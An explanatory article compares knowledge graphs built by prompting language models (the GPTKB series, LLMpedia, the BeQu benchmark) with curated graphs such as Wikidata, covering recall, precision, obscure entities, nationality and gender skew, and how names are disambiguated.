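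They also had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 write encyclopedias from the same starting point, and compared the first 120,000 subjects from each of the three models. Only 20,417 subjects appeared in all three, which is 17 percent of each model's subjects and 7.3 percent of the roughly 280,000 different subjects they produced in total.

Saeed and Razniewski read this as a real difference in what the models know, arguing that earlier work on repeated runs rules out chance differences. But that work, by Giordano and Razniewski, showed only that changing the starting entity makes no more difference than repeating the run. Its two Babylon runs of the same model had an overlap of only 0.33, compared with an average of 0.19 between two different models in LLMpedia's articles on Babylon. The studies used different models and formats, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models do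 differ and that a good part of the gap would appear between two runs of one model. Each list also stops at 120,000, so a subject that one model reaches early and another reaches late counts as a disagreement.

Of the subjects the models shared, 94 percent had a Wikipedia article, compared with 71 to 72 percent of subjects drawn from each model's list. Combining graphs from several models would therefore mainly add obscure entities, which are the hardest to check.

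### How many known facts does a model state?

BeQu measures recall for one entity at a time. Its reference set has about 110 triples per entity, which Llama 4 Scout extracted from the entity's Wikipedia article (about 17) and web search snippets (about 94). For each of 1,000 sampled reference triples, the judge checks whether the triple follows from everything the model generated about that entity.

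No model had a recall above 35 percent:

| Model | Triples per entity | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 64.0% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 84.4% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 88.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 55.1% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 88.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 4 | 92.8% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 27.6% | 5.6% |

Among the best models, higher recall comes with lower precision, but how much lower varies. Gemma 3 4B does badly on both measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro matches DeepSeek V3.2's recall with about a third as many triples and far higher precision.

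Giordano and Razniewski combine precision and recall in the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest with 0.45, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.40. The number of triples per entity had no clear relation to a model's F1 score.

Newer models generally have higher recall. Across the nine OpenAI models, the F1 score rose from 0.14 to 0.44, mostly because recall improved. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with the highest precision of the nine (87.7 percent) but a recall of only 13.5 percent, well below that of the earlier GPT-5.1.

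### Can a different prompt or setting raise recall?

Giordano and Razniewski also varied how much the models reasoned, how many facts the prompt suggested, and which relations the models could use. The last three rows of this table come from tests with reasoning switched off, so their starting points are lower.

| Change | Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort from low to high | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.2% → 30.6% | 85.3% → 76.9% |
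| Reasoning effort from low to high | GPT-5.4 | 24.4% → 26.0% | 83.5% → 85.1% |
| Facts suggested for popular subjects from 5–10 to 33–66 | GPT-5.4 | 20.7% → 27.9% | 77.7% → 72.0% |
| Relations limited to a Schema.org list | GPT-5.4 | 25% → 12% | 71% → 84% |
| Relations limited to a Wikidata list | GPT-5.4 | 25% → 13% | 71% → 83% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.6 mainly by making it answer more often. At low effort it returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities, compared with 15 at high effort. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed.

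Asking for too few facts can limit how many a model returns, but asking for more stops helping quite early. When the prompt suggested 100 to 200 facts for popular subjects instead of 33 to 66, GPT-5.4 returned 26 triples on average instead of 24, and its recall stayed at 27 percent. DeepSeek V3.2 returned 56 triples instead of 38, but its recall fell slightly and its precision dropped from 55 to 49 percent.

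Restricting the relations GPT-5.4 could use halved its recall, mostly because the list of allowed relations was short. When the prompt told GPT-5.4 to follow Schema.org or Wikidata conventions without giving a list, its recall was 22 percent for Schema.org and 20 percent for Wikidata. With a list, it used only 41 different relations for Schema.org and 64 for Wikidata, compared with more than 3,000 with the open prompt. GPT-5.4 had drawn up the lists from the most popular relations, so they cover a small part of Wikidata's vocabulary. The result therefore doesn't show how much a model could state if it could choose from all of Wikidata's relations.

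### Why the recall figures are approximate

BeQu's reference set is incomplete, and some of its triples are wrong or irrelevant. About 85 percent of the set comes from web snippets, and triples from that source scored very poorly in the judge's own precision check. A model that omits the irrelevant triples gives a better answer but gets lower recall.

The judge for recall is also strict. One reference triple states that the Ramal de Braga, in Portugal, is a branch line. A model described it as a railway line and gave its connections, operator and length, but the judge still counted the fact as missing. Giordano and Razniewski scored the reference triples as if a model had produced them, to see how high a score could go. The reference triples scored 92.9 percent, so even a complete answer would fall short of 100.

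Both problems make the models look worse than they are. The limit of 20 pages probably makes them look better, because those pages hold only about 41 percent of the information in 200. If GPT-5.4 stated none of the facts that appear only in the further pages, its recall against 200 pages would be 0.41 × 26.4, or about 11 percent. The model would state some of those facts, so the real figure would lie somewhere between 11 and 26 percent.

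None of this affects the ranking of models much, since they are all scored against the same reference set, but it makes it hard to say whether a recall of 25 or 35 percent is high. Wikidata's own recall on the same test would be a useful comparison, but BeQu doesn't report it. Wikidata might not score much higher than the models, since GPT-5.4 reached 26 percent with 20 triples per entity, and 62 percent of BeQu's entities have fewer than 20 statements on Wikidata, some of which only give the entity's ID in another database.

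### Does the model lack the fact, or just not state it?

To find out, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on each fact in two ways:

- **Is the fact stored?** The model gets the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, and has to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The fact counts as stored if more than half of its gradable answers to either task are right, out of eight attempts, with reasoning switched off.
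- **Can the model recall it?** The model gets four questions without the article. For the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, two ask where Oasis first played and two ask which band first played there. It has to pass all four.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of them without reasoning, and 11 to 12 percent with reasoning. Most of their errors were therefore failures to recall stored facts.

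Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-read fifth of pages and 99.5 percent from the most-read fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 63 percent of the stored facts from the least-read pages and 85 percent of those from the most-read. A graph built from model memory will therefore miss many obscure facts that the model has stored.

The test gives the model a passage of about a hundred words, which is a strong hint, although Calderon and colleagues tried to leave out facts that a model could guess from it. All the facts come from Wikipedia, so the study doesn't cover the obscure entities that Wikidata lacks. The recall test is also stricter than building a graph requires, because a graph needs the model to produce each triple in only one direction.

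In one respect, though, building a graph is harder for the model than answering these questions, because the GPTKB prompt gives only a name and the model has to supply the relations itself. The strongest models can recall about 70 percent of Wikipedia facts when a question names the relation, but they state only a quarter to a third of BeQu's reference facts. The open prompt probably explains part of that difference, as does BeQu's noisier reference set.

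Having the model list the relations first, as LMCRAWL's two-stage prompts do, doesn't fix low recall for strong models. GPT-5.4's recall was 21 percent with these prompts, lower than with the single prompt, although Llama 4 Scout's rose from 6 to 13 percent.

A model may omit some facts because of how a company trained it to behave. When Giordano and Razniewski asked GPT-5.4 about 100 people, it returned an empty list for 32 of them, compared with at most 16 in 100 for each of the other nine subject areas they tested. They suspect that the model abstained deliberately, possibly because of safety training, rather than because it lacked the information.

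However, asking again more directly doesn't always retrieve a missing fact. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages that v1.5 records for only one of the spouses and prompted GPT-4.1 for the missing record. It gave the right name in 9 percent of cases, no answer in 13 percent, and an invented one in the rest. Some of the original triples may have been false, leaving no right answer to find.

Repeating the whole run produces more triples. Together, the ten Babylon runs produced more than four times as many different triples as an average single run, though some of these are rewordings of others.

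Even a very large number of attempts can miss a fact that the model has stored. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three small open models on about 1,700 questions made from Wikidata triples about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and scored every answer in two ways. One used the model's output probabilities. The other used a simple classifier that they had trained to tell right answers from wrong ones by looking at the model's internal activity. They defined knowledge of a fact as

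knowledge = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

If there are two right answers ("NYC" and "New York City") and three wrong ones, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A method that ranks five of those pairs correctly scores 0.83.

The classifier's scores were on average 40 percent higher, in relative terms, than the scores based on the outputs. The gap was 57 percent for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B. For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list, the classifier ranked it above every wrong one in 9 percent of all questions, even though the model had never produced it.

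The study tested only small models from 2023 and 2024 on four relations, so the size of the gap may not carry over to the models behind GPTKB. Using the classifier to choose among the sampled answers made the models 12 percent more accurate in relative terms. Nobody outside OpenAI can use this method on the GPTKB models, because it requires access to a model's internal activity.

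## Which kinds of entities and relations does each source handle well?

Graphs built from model memory are strongest on well-documented events, places and creative works, and on loosely defined facts such as what a person is known for. Curated graphs are stronger on identifiers, complete lists and the millions of obscure entities that volunteers import in bulk. Models produce far fewer statements about obscure entities than about famous ones, but the better models are nearly as accurate on the obscure ones. Both kinds of graph are skewed by nationality and gender, and the gender skew in the GPTKB series reversed between v1.5 and 2.0.

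### What is in each graph?

People are the largest group in GPTKB v1.5, while scholarly articles are the largest in Wikidata. The shares below come from Ghosh and colleagues' audit of v1.5.

| GPTKB v1.5 | Share of entities | Wikidata | Share of entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | Scholarly articles | 38% |
| Films | 2% | People | 10% |
| Companies | 2% | Astronomical objects | 7% |
| Books | 2% | | |

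Songs, fictional characters, albums, cities and villages come next in v1.5, each making up between 1 and 2 percent of the graph. Together, the kinds named so far make up only a third of the graph, and the rest is spread over about 32,000 classes.

Much of the contrast comes from Wikidata's scholarly articles. Without them, people would make up 16 percent of Wikidata (10 ÷ 62), close to the 19 percent in v1.5. Wikidata still covers far more people, with more than 11 million against 1.2 million.

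Ghosh and colleagues also sorted 1,000 random entities from v1.5 into the branches of a class hierarchy the model had created. The humanities accounted for 60 percent, the arts 24 percent, business 7 percent, technology 4 percent and science 0.2 percent. The model had made science, technology, engineering and mathematics separate main branches, but few of the entities fell under them. The humanities figure is hard to interpret because it probably includes most of the people and places.

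### Which subjects do models get right?

The audit also gives the accuracy of v1.5's triples in seven subject areas, as judged by Llama 3.1 70B from search results:

| Subject area | True | False | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 75.7% | 17.5% | 6.8% |
| People | 74.2% | 19.3% | 6.5% |
| Politics | 72.7% | 27.3% | 0% |
| Organisations | 72.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| Science | 70.6% | 23.8% | 5.6% |
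| Business | 68.9% | 23.0% | 8.1% |
| Sports | 67.5% | 24.1% | 8.4% |

Ghosh and colleagues don't give the number of triples in each row, but the percentages are consistent with 103 for locations and 83 for sports. The Wilson intervals would then be about 67 to 83 percent for locations and 57 to 77 percent for sports, which overlap so much that the order of the rows could be due to chance. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models do worse on sports and business because facts in those areas are more often numerical and change more often. That is reasonable, but they didn't test it in the audit.

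Their explanation for politics is much weaker. They suggest that the error rate is high and plausible triples are absent because political debate is polarised, which leads the model to make confident but often wrong statements. But the shares of true and false triples, 72.7 and 27.3 percent, are 8 and 3 out of 11, so the row may describe only 11 triples (or 22, or 33). If 7 percent of triples in every subject were plausible, a sample of 11 would contain none of them about 45 percent of the time. With 11 triples, the interval for the share of true triples would be 43 to 90 percent.

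The BeQu benchmark offers a better comparison because Giordano and Razniewski tested three models on 100 Wikipedia entities from each of ten subject areas. The table shows seven of the ten.

| Subject area | GPT-5.4 precision | GPT-5.4 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 85.7% | 39.6% | 66.4% |
| Scientific concepts | 84.3% | 29.1% | 59.8% |
| Works of art | 89.3% | 27.7% | 48.4% |
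| Organisations | 87.6% | 27.1% | 55.1% |
| Animals | 87.4% | 22.2% | 61.1% |
| Locations | 81.6% | 20.7% | 50.5% |
| People | 81.6% | 13.5% | 35.3% |

Events had the highest F1 score for all three models and people had the lowest. One likely reason is that an event's name often contains several facts about it. "2003 Italian Open" includes the year, the country and a strong hint of the sport, whereas a person's name contains almost no information about them.

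GPT-5.4's precision varied by only about 10 points across the ten areas, from 81.6 percent for people and locations to 92.1 percent for plants. Its recall varied much more. Recall for people was low partly because the model returned an empty list for 32 of them. Without those 32, recall for people rises from 13.5 to about 20 percent (13.5 ÷ 0.68), roughly the same as for locations. Empty lists can't fully explain the low recall, though, because people were also the weakest area for DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout, and only about a third of DeepSeek's triples about people were supported.

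People rank second of seven in the audit and last of ten in BeQu. The two studies used different models and judges, and they also chose people differently. BeQu drew them at random from Wikipedia, which has articles on many minor athletes and local politicians. The people in v1.5 are those GPT-4.1 named while describing something else.

### Does accuracy fall for obscure entities?

Studies may also disagree about the long tail because of who chooses the entities. Tests that take their questions from existing databases find that models do much worse on obscure entities. The v1.5 audit, however, found no loss of accuracy as the program moved further from Vannevar Bush, even though the share of entities found in Wikidata kept falling.

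Poor results on obscure entities are usually attributed to the training text. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a very uneven distribution in which most knowledge appears only rarely.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, measured the effect of popularity with 18,171 questions made from DBpedia, the film database IMDb, the book site Goodreads and two indexes of academic literature. They ranked the entities by popularity, using votes or views where available and otherwise mostly the number of recorded facts or works. They then split each ranking into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. Popularity is so uneven that the top group of films (the "head") had 767 titles and the bottom group (the "tail") had 7.5 million. Models could answer "unsure".

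| | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: right | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4: wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4: unsure or no answer | 36.4% | 46.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4: right, of the questions it answered | 63% | 63% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B: right, of the questions it answered | 35% | 29% | 14% |

GPT-4's share of right answers fell by half from head to tail entities, mainly because it answered fewer questions. When it did answer, its accuracy fell from 63 to 54 percent, and from 61 to 56 percent on the DBpedia questions alone. The drop was much larger for films, from 80 to 43 percent. Llama 2, an open model from the same year, was much worse at declining questions it couldn't answer correctly, and only one in seven of its answers about tail entities was right.

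These models are more than three years old, and today's models make far fewer mistakes on common facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly give the same answers to ordinary factual questions, so it tests them on rarely mentioned facts, which are harder. However, newer results from Giordano and Razniewski show that models still do worse on obscure subjects than on famous ones.

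Sun and colleagues chose both the entity and the fact to ask about, so GPT-4 could only answer or decline. A model that builds a graph can leave out any fact it is unsure of, and the program asks it only about entities it has already mentioned. If this freedom keeps accuracy up, precision should fall most when the tester chooses both the entity and the fact, and least when the model does.

| Test | Who chooses the entity | Who chooses the fact | Precision, popular | Precision, obscure |
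|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-Tail, Llama 2 70B | tester | tester | 35% | 14% |
| Head-to-Tail, GPT-4 | tester | tester | 63% | 54% |
| BeQu, DeepSeek V3.2 | tester | model | 63% | 51% |
| BeQu, GPT-5.4 | tester | model | 79% | 76% |
| v1.5 audit, GPT-4.1 | model | model | about 75% | about 75% |

For the BeQu rows, Giordano and Razniewski measured popularity by the number of Wikidata statements, comparing entities with 50 or more against those with fewer than 20. GPT-5.4's recall was 39 percent for the popular entities and 24 percent for the obscure ones, but its precision barely changed. Like GPT-4, it mainly produced fewer of the known facts about obscure subjects.

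The table fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The model matters at least as much as who chooses the facts, since DeepSeek V3.2 lost 12 points in the same test where GPT-5.4 lost 3. Choosing the facts also isn't enough to make a weaker model reliable on little-known people. In a test from *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a paper about reducing copyright risk, Llama 3.1 70B wrote short biographies of people chosen by the testers. It could decide what to mention, but its claims were still substantially less precise for little-known people than for well-known ones.

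The flat accuracy in the audit also needs some caution. Ghosh and colleagues take it as strong evidence that the model's knowledge extends well into the long tail. There are three reasons to doubt that it shows so much:

- **Distance isn't the same as obscurity.** V1.5 has many duplicates, so its outer layers may contain variant names of famous things that don't match a Wikidata item. These make a layer look more obscure than it is, while the facts about them remain easy to get right.
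- **The samples are small.** With 100 triples per layer and 75 percent of them true, the interval for one layer is about 66 to 82 percent. A decline of a few points over the whole graph would not show.
- **Other graphs did get worse.** In the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues found that quality fell with distance, though it did not collapse. The share of claims that sources supported in LLMpedia also fell steeply, though the share they refuted did not rise.

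To test this directly, someone could pick entities from Wikidata that are as thinly documented as those in v1.5's outer layers and give GPT-4.1 the same prompt for them. If its precision fell well below 75 percent, the choice of entities would explain the flat result.

High precision in a model's graph doesn't carry over when the user, like the testers, chooses obscure entities, such as every village in a region or every player in a minor league. Curated graphs don't show the same weakness, at least in DBpedia, where entities with fewer triples were slightly more accurate than those with many. The more common problem in curated graphs is that an obscure entity has very few triples.

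### Which relations are easier?

How common a relation is doesn't seem to matter much. Sun and colleagues divided their DBpedia questions by how often each relation occurs in the graph. GPT-4 answered 43 percent of the questions about common relations correctly and 37 percent of those about rare ones, but ChatGPT did better on the rare ones, with 22 percent against 19. There was no consistent pattern across the 16 models. They suggest two reasons. The name of a relation usually explains what it means, and rare relations often describe famous entities. One question asked for the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, which is Churchill College, Cambridge. (GPT-4 answered Balliol, another Oxford college.)

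The number of possible answers may matter more. The relation "constellation" has only 88 possible objects, while "spouse" has hundreds of thousands. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, studied 16 Wikidata relations in four small open models. They gave a model a sentence with the two names blanked out, such as "She is the wife of Bollywood actor ___ and mother of ___", and had it write out the completed text. They read the model's internal activity just before it produced the second name. From five examples of each relation, they trained a simple classifier to tell which of the 16 relations the sentence expressed. Here are some of the results for Qwen3 4B:

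| Relation | Different objects in Wikidata | Classifier's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 88 | 98.8 |
| Voice type | 96 | 83.0 |
| Original language of a film or show | 783 | 82.9 |
| Crosses (as a bridge crosses a river) | 15,572 | 82.4 |
| Member of | 79,764 | 57.2 |
| Child | 1,216,423 | 45.9 |
| Spouse | 826,642 | 37.8 |
| Part of | 576,931 | 26.9 |

Relations with fewer possible objects were generally easier to identify, and the order was similar for the other three models. The scores measure whether the classifier recognises the relation, not whether the model gives the right object. Some scores are also low because the list of 16 relations includes "mother", "child" and "spouse", which all connect two people and are easy to confuse.

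Accuracy is still likely to follow the same pattern, because when a relation has few possible answers, a model can often guess the right one without remembering the fact. For example, it can guess that a French film was originally in French, but not who the director's spouse is. High accuracy on relations like "original language" is therefore weaker evidence that a model has memorised the facts.

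Models handle exact values less well. Among the triples in BeQu that the sources contradicted, Giordano and Razniewski found that birth dates, death dates, nationalities, birthplaces and film directors were some of the most frequent relations. They rank high partly because models use them so often. One model gave Mikhail Pashnin's date of birth as 11 May 1986, while the reference has 11 May 1989. Another gave the American politician Whitmell P. Martin's nationality as British.

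A single graph can give different values for the same measurement. The first GPTKB has five entries for the river Elbe, of which three give its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. Entries for facts that change, such as a company's revenue or a player's club, can also become outdated.

Models are more likely to do well on facts that follow a pattern repeated often in the training text. Ghosh and colleagues counted the years in v1.5 and found unexpected spikes at 1753 (2,934 triples) and 1758 (4,233 triples). More than 80 percent of these triples give the year someone first described a plant or animal species. Carl Linnaeus published the founding works of modern botanical and zoological naming in those two years, and biologists attach the year to the names of the species he described.

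### Facts about importance, style and hobbies

The GPTKB graphs contain many facts about why an entity is notable. The relations "notableWork", with 1.5 million triples, and "notableFor", with almost a million, are among the ten most frequent in v1.5. Ghosh and colleagues call such relations soft or subjective and note that they are much more prominent in v1.5 than in Wikidata.

Hu and colleagues identified three relations in the first GPTKB that they say Wikidata does not model: "historicalSignificance" (396,000 triples), "artStyle" (174,000) and "hobbies" (44,000). Wikidata does have some relations of this kind, including one for a person's notable works, but its editors mostly record facts that a source can settle, such as the year a painter died. Choosing among several descriptions of the painter's style is much harder.

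These facts help answer common questions. Hu and colleagues show that the GPTKB 2.0 website can answer "What is Budapest known for?" by looking up "notableFor" for the city. In Wikidata, a program would have to work out the answer from other facts, such as which of the city's buildings are heritage sites.

These vague triples are also hard to check, and some of the lists look padded. The first GPTKB's entry for Vienna has 58 triples, many of which use "famousFor", with values that include Beethoven, the State Ballet, a jazz festival, a book fair and a coffee festival. Many of the values are phrases rather than entities, so a query can't follow them any further. In GPTKB v1.5, "notableFor" is one of the most frequent relations whose objects are literals.

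### What do curated graphs do best?

**Identifiers.** A library number or database code is nearly arbitrary, so a model can't infer it from other facts it has learned, and one wrong digit makes it useless. GPT-4.1 recalled the IMDb code of a television series, but Llama 4 Scout invented Wikidata identifiers during the Babylon runs. Curated graphs copy identifiers from the databases that issue them, so programs can combine Wikidata with other collections.

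Contact details for people are almost absent from v1.5. Of its 1.2 million people, two have a phone number and one has an email address. This gap may be deliberate, since companies train their models not to reveal personal data.

When volunteers import an official register, the graph gets the complete list. A language model lists the entries its prompt brings out, and may add some that don't belong. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 members of the eurozone, which has 21. Hu and colleagues attribute the extra entries to the difficulty of distinguishing countries from their governments. For longer lists, the result also depends on which entities the program reached before it stopped.

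Scholarly articles and astronomical objects, whose records were imported in bulk, make up 45 percent of Wikidata. Few of them have had more than a line or two of ordinary text written about them. The scholarly records are useful to researchers compiling bibliographies.

Head-to-Tail suggests that models remember this kind of material poorly. GPT-4 answered 10 percent of its questions about researchers, papers, journals and conferences correctly and 7 percent incorrectly, and was unsure about the rest. Even for the most popular academic entities, it was right only 16 percent of the time. When asked where the computer scientist Josef Kittler received his PhD, it answered Surrey instead of Cambridge. Newer models would do better, but most articles are so rarely discussed that the gap to a bibliographic database probably remains large.

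Sun and colleagues concluded that popular facts should exist both in the model and in a graph, while less popular and recent facts might be best kept as triples. Their results for popular facts are out of date, but newer tests still support using triples for less popular and recent ones.

### Nationality and language

Americans make up nearly a third of the people with a recorded nationality in v1.5. Ghosh and colleagues compared the shares with the world's population:

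| Nationality | Share in GPTKB v1.5 | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| American | 31.5% | 4.3% |
| British | 12.4% | 0.8% |
| French | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| German | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Indian | 3.6% | 18.2% |
| Canadian | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Chinese | about 1% | 17.6% |

Americans, Britons, Canadians and Australians together account for half of the recorded nationalities. The United States also has 32 percent of the cities in v1.5 and 22 percent of the companies, while China has 2.7 percent of the cities and 4.5 percent of the companies.

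World population is a crude baseline, because the graph includes historical figures and we wouldn't expect every country to have the same share of people with a public record. Wikidata would be a better baseline. Hu and colleagues write that the first GPTKB was more skewed towards English-speaking countries than Wikidata, but they give no Wikidata figures, so the size of the difference is unclear.

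The skew toward Americans persists across the GPTKB series. The first GPTKB lists 119,000 people as American and 3,000 as Chinese, a ratio of about 40 to 1. A query on GPTKB 2.0 gives 86,000 and 1,000, or about 86 to 1. The second ratio may be higher partly because GPTKB 2.0 is smaller and so includes fewer of the less prominent people.

Language coverage is harder to compare because the researchers wrote all the GPTKB prompts in English. Language-detection software classified 91.5 percent of v1.5's content as English. The rest is spread over many languages, and much of it is poorly connected to the English part. Of the paths that lead from an English entity to a non-English one, only 22.6 percent return to English. For Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew entities, fewer than 10 percent do. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the model organises much of its non-English knowledge in separate clusters.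 Language detection is unreliable on strings as short as a triple, so the exact shares are uncertain.

GPTKB 2.0 is more restrictive. Its prompt for sorting objects is used to check whether a phrase is an English named entity in Latin script, so a name written in Chinese characters should count as a literal, and the program won't query the model about it. Part of the skew in this graph therefore comes from the prompt. Wikidata avoids the problem because its identifiers don't depend on any language.

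### Gender

The three GPTKB graphs differ widely in how many women they record for each man:

| Graph | Model | Female | Male | Women per man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 15,000 | 8,000 | 1.9 |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 196,000 | 168,000 | 1.16 |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 34,000 | 70,000 | 0.49 |
| Wikidata | – | – | – | about 0.2 |

Ghosh and colleagues cite the Wikidata figure, about one woman for every five men, from a 2025 study of gender on Wikipedia. One would expect a low ratio in a graph that depends on published sources, because those sources have paid more attention to men.

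Ghosh and colleagues attribute the high ratio of women to men in v1.5 to gender debiasing, meaning that OpenAI trained the model to give women more weight. That may be part of it, but the counts include only the roughly 22 percent of people in v1.5 for whom the model generated a gender. If it did so more often for women, the ratio could be high even in a graph with more men than women.

GPTKB seems to state gender more often for women than for men. In v1.5, there are 3.12 women for every man among politicians with a stated gender, although most politicians in most countries are men. In the first version, nearly twice as many people were labelled female as male, but when Hu and colleagues guessed gender from first names, 47 percent of the names were male and 37 percent female. Ordinary articles show a similar pattern, often mentioning that someone was the first woman to hold an office but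 seldom that an office-holder was a man.

Gender ratios in v1.5 also follow occupational stereotypes, with 39.5 women per man among nurses and 0.38 among software engineers. The ratio of 0.03 for actors means little, because the graph lists most women in that profession as actresses.

It isn't clear why the ratio reversed in GPTKB 2.0. The researchers changed the model, added descriptions to the prompt, asked for fewer facts about popular subjects and built a smaller graph, and any of these could affect how often a triple states someone's gender. Each figure therefore describes only one model and setup. Finding out whether a graph contains more men or women would require looking up the gender of everyone in a random sample of its people, including those whose gender the graph doesn't state.

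## Are entities, relations and classes kept in order?

GPTKB 2.0 usually identifies the right person or thing behind a name, which the earlier GPTKB graphs could not do reliably. It still has about 16 times as many relations as Wikidata, which makes it hard to query. Wikidata and DBpedia have dependable identifiers because people maintain them, but DBpedia gives many entities the wrong type, and Wikidata's class hierarchy has at times placed cities under mathematical objects.

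### One name for two things, two names for one thing

A language model learns from text and has no identifier for the thing a string refers to. The first GPTKB and GPTKB v1.5 use names as identifiers, so they have trouble with homonyms (one name for several things) and synonyms (several names for one thing).

When the program prompts for facts about "Munich", the model will most likely describe the city, and the 2005 film gets no entry. The triple (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich) then lists the city as a notable work of the French actor. Synonyms, by contrast, split the facts about one entity across several entries. If a graph has separate entries for "MBTA" and "Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority", a query for either name finds only some of the facts about Boston's transport agency.

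In curated graphs, people have already settled most of these cases. Wikipedia can't have two articles with the same title, so the film and the city are separate in DBpedia too. Two Wikidata items can share a label but not an identifier (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024, *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*). A program that builds a new graph can reuse these decisions by linking each name to a Wikipedia page or Wikidata item, but Hu and colleagues point out that this limits what the graph can cover.

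Synonyms are a more common problem than shared names. About 815,000 (35 percent) of the names in the GPTKB 2.0 run were extra names for entities that already had one, while only 131,990 of the graph's entities share their main name with another entity.

Hu and colleagues also built two graphs about ancient Babylon, one with disambiguation and one that used names as identifiers, and stopped both at 2,700 entities. In the first, 883 of the entities had 4,670 names between them. Only 447 of those 883 were in the name-based graph, where duplicates took up much of the space. The name-based graph also conflated Paris, the Trojan prince, with the French capital.

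### How the first GPTKB merged relations

For the first GPTKB, the team merged duplicates after the prompting had ended. In the December 2024 version of the paper, the rule for merging relations uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from text so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. Phrases that mean nearly the same thing have a similarity close to 1, and unrelated phrases have a similarity close to 0.

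The program sorts the relations by frequency. For each relation r, it finds the most similar relation among the more frequent ones, and merges the two if

similarity > 1.2 × log f(r) ÷ log f(most frequent relation)

where f is the number of triples that use a relation. The most frequent relation is "instance of", with 3.1 million triples in the finished graph. For a relation with 100 triples, the threshold is 1.2 × 4.61 ÷ 14.95, or 0.37.

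| Triples that use the relation | Similarity needed to merge |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 0 |
| 10 | above 0.18 |
| 100 | above 0.37 |
| 1,000 | above 0.55 |
| 100,000 | above 0.92 |
| about 257,000 or more | above 1, so it never merges |

Hu and colleagues designed the rule to remove rare relations more aggressively and chose the factor 1.2 by inspecting small test sets. This is reasonable because a rare name is often a variant of a common one. But a relation that occurs only once merges with its nearest neighbour even if the two have little in common.

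Merges can also form chains, because a relation joins whatever group its nearest neighbour already belongs to. If "trained by" is closest to "taught by", and "taught by" has already joined "student of", then "trained by" becomes "student of" too, even though the program never checked whether "trained by" and "student of" were similar enough.

The rule also ignores direction. "Founder" and "founder of" look almost the same to a program that compares wording, but they point opposite ways:

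- (Raytheon, founder, Vannevar Bush)
- (Vannevar Bush, founder of, Raytheon)

If the program merges them, the second triple becomes (Vannevar Bush, founder, Raytheon), which means that Raytheon founded Bush. Ghosh and colleagues found this error in v1.5, which uses the same kind of merging. In that version, "founder", "author" and "abbreviation" appeared to work in both directions, as "spouse" does.

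On average, the rule combined about 437 names into each relation, far more than the merging method in the paper's final version did. A strict threshold leaves many duplicates and a loose one creates many false merges, so adjusting the threshold can't solve both problems.

The first GPTKB removed duplicates only among people, so the river Elbe kept its five entries. Two people were merged if they had the same birth date, a name similarity above 0.85 and 30 percent identical triples. This can merge "John F. Kennedy" with "John Fitzgerald Kennedy", but not if the model gave them different birth dates or worded the facts differently. Merging also can't separate the two Munichs, because by then the model has already described only one of them, or a mixture of both.

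### How GPTKB 2.0 works out what a name refers to

GPTKB 2.0 relies on the triple in which a name appears, which usually provides enough context to tell what it refers to. When the model states that *Munich* is a notable work of Mathieu Amalric, the program goes through these steps:

1. **Search.** It finds the five existing entities whose names are most similar to "Munich". One is the city, with the description "The capital of the German state of Bavaria".
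2. **First decision.** GPT-5-mini receives the triple and the five candidates with their descriptions. It can choose a candidate, "none of the above" or "unsure". If it chooses a candidate, the program adds the new name to that entity's list of names. If it is unsure, the triple's object gets no identifier.
3. **Description.** If it chooses "none of the above", GPT-5.1 writes a one-sentence description of the new entity from the name and the triple, in this case of a 2005 film.
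4. **Second decision.** The program looks for entities with exactly the same name and picks the five with the most similar descriptions. GPT-5-mini compares these with the new description. The film becomes a new entity only if none of them matches.

The second decision matters when many entities share a name. For example, 309 entities are called Faculty of Law, so a list of five chosen by name alone will usually omit the right one. Comparing descriptions should bring up the faculty at the right university. Over the first 500,000 entities, the second decision caught about 105,000 duplicates, while 1.4 million entities entered the graph as new, so about one in 14 of the entities that passed the first decision as new was already in the graph.

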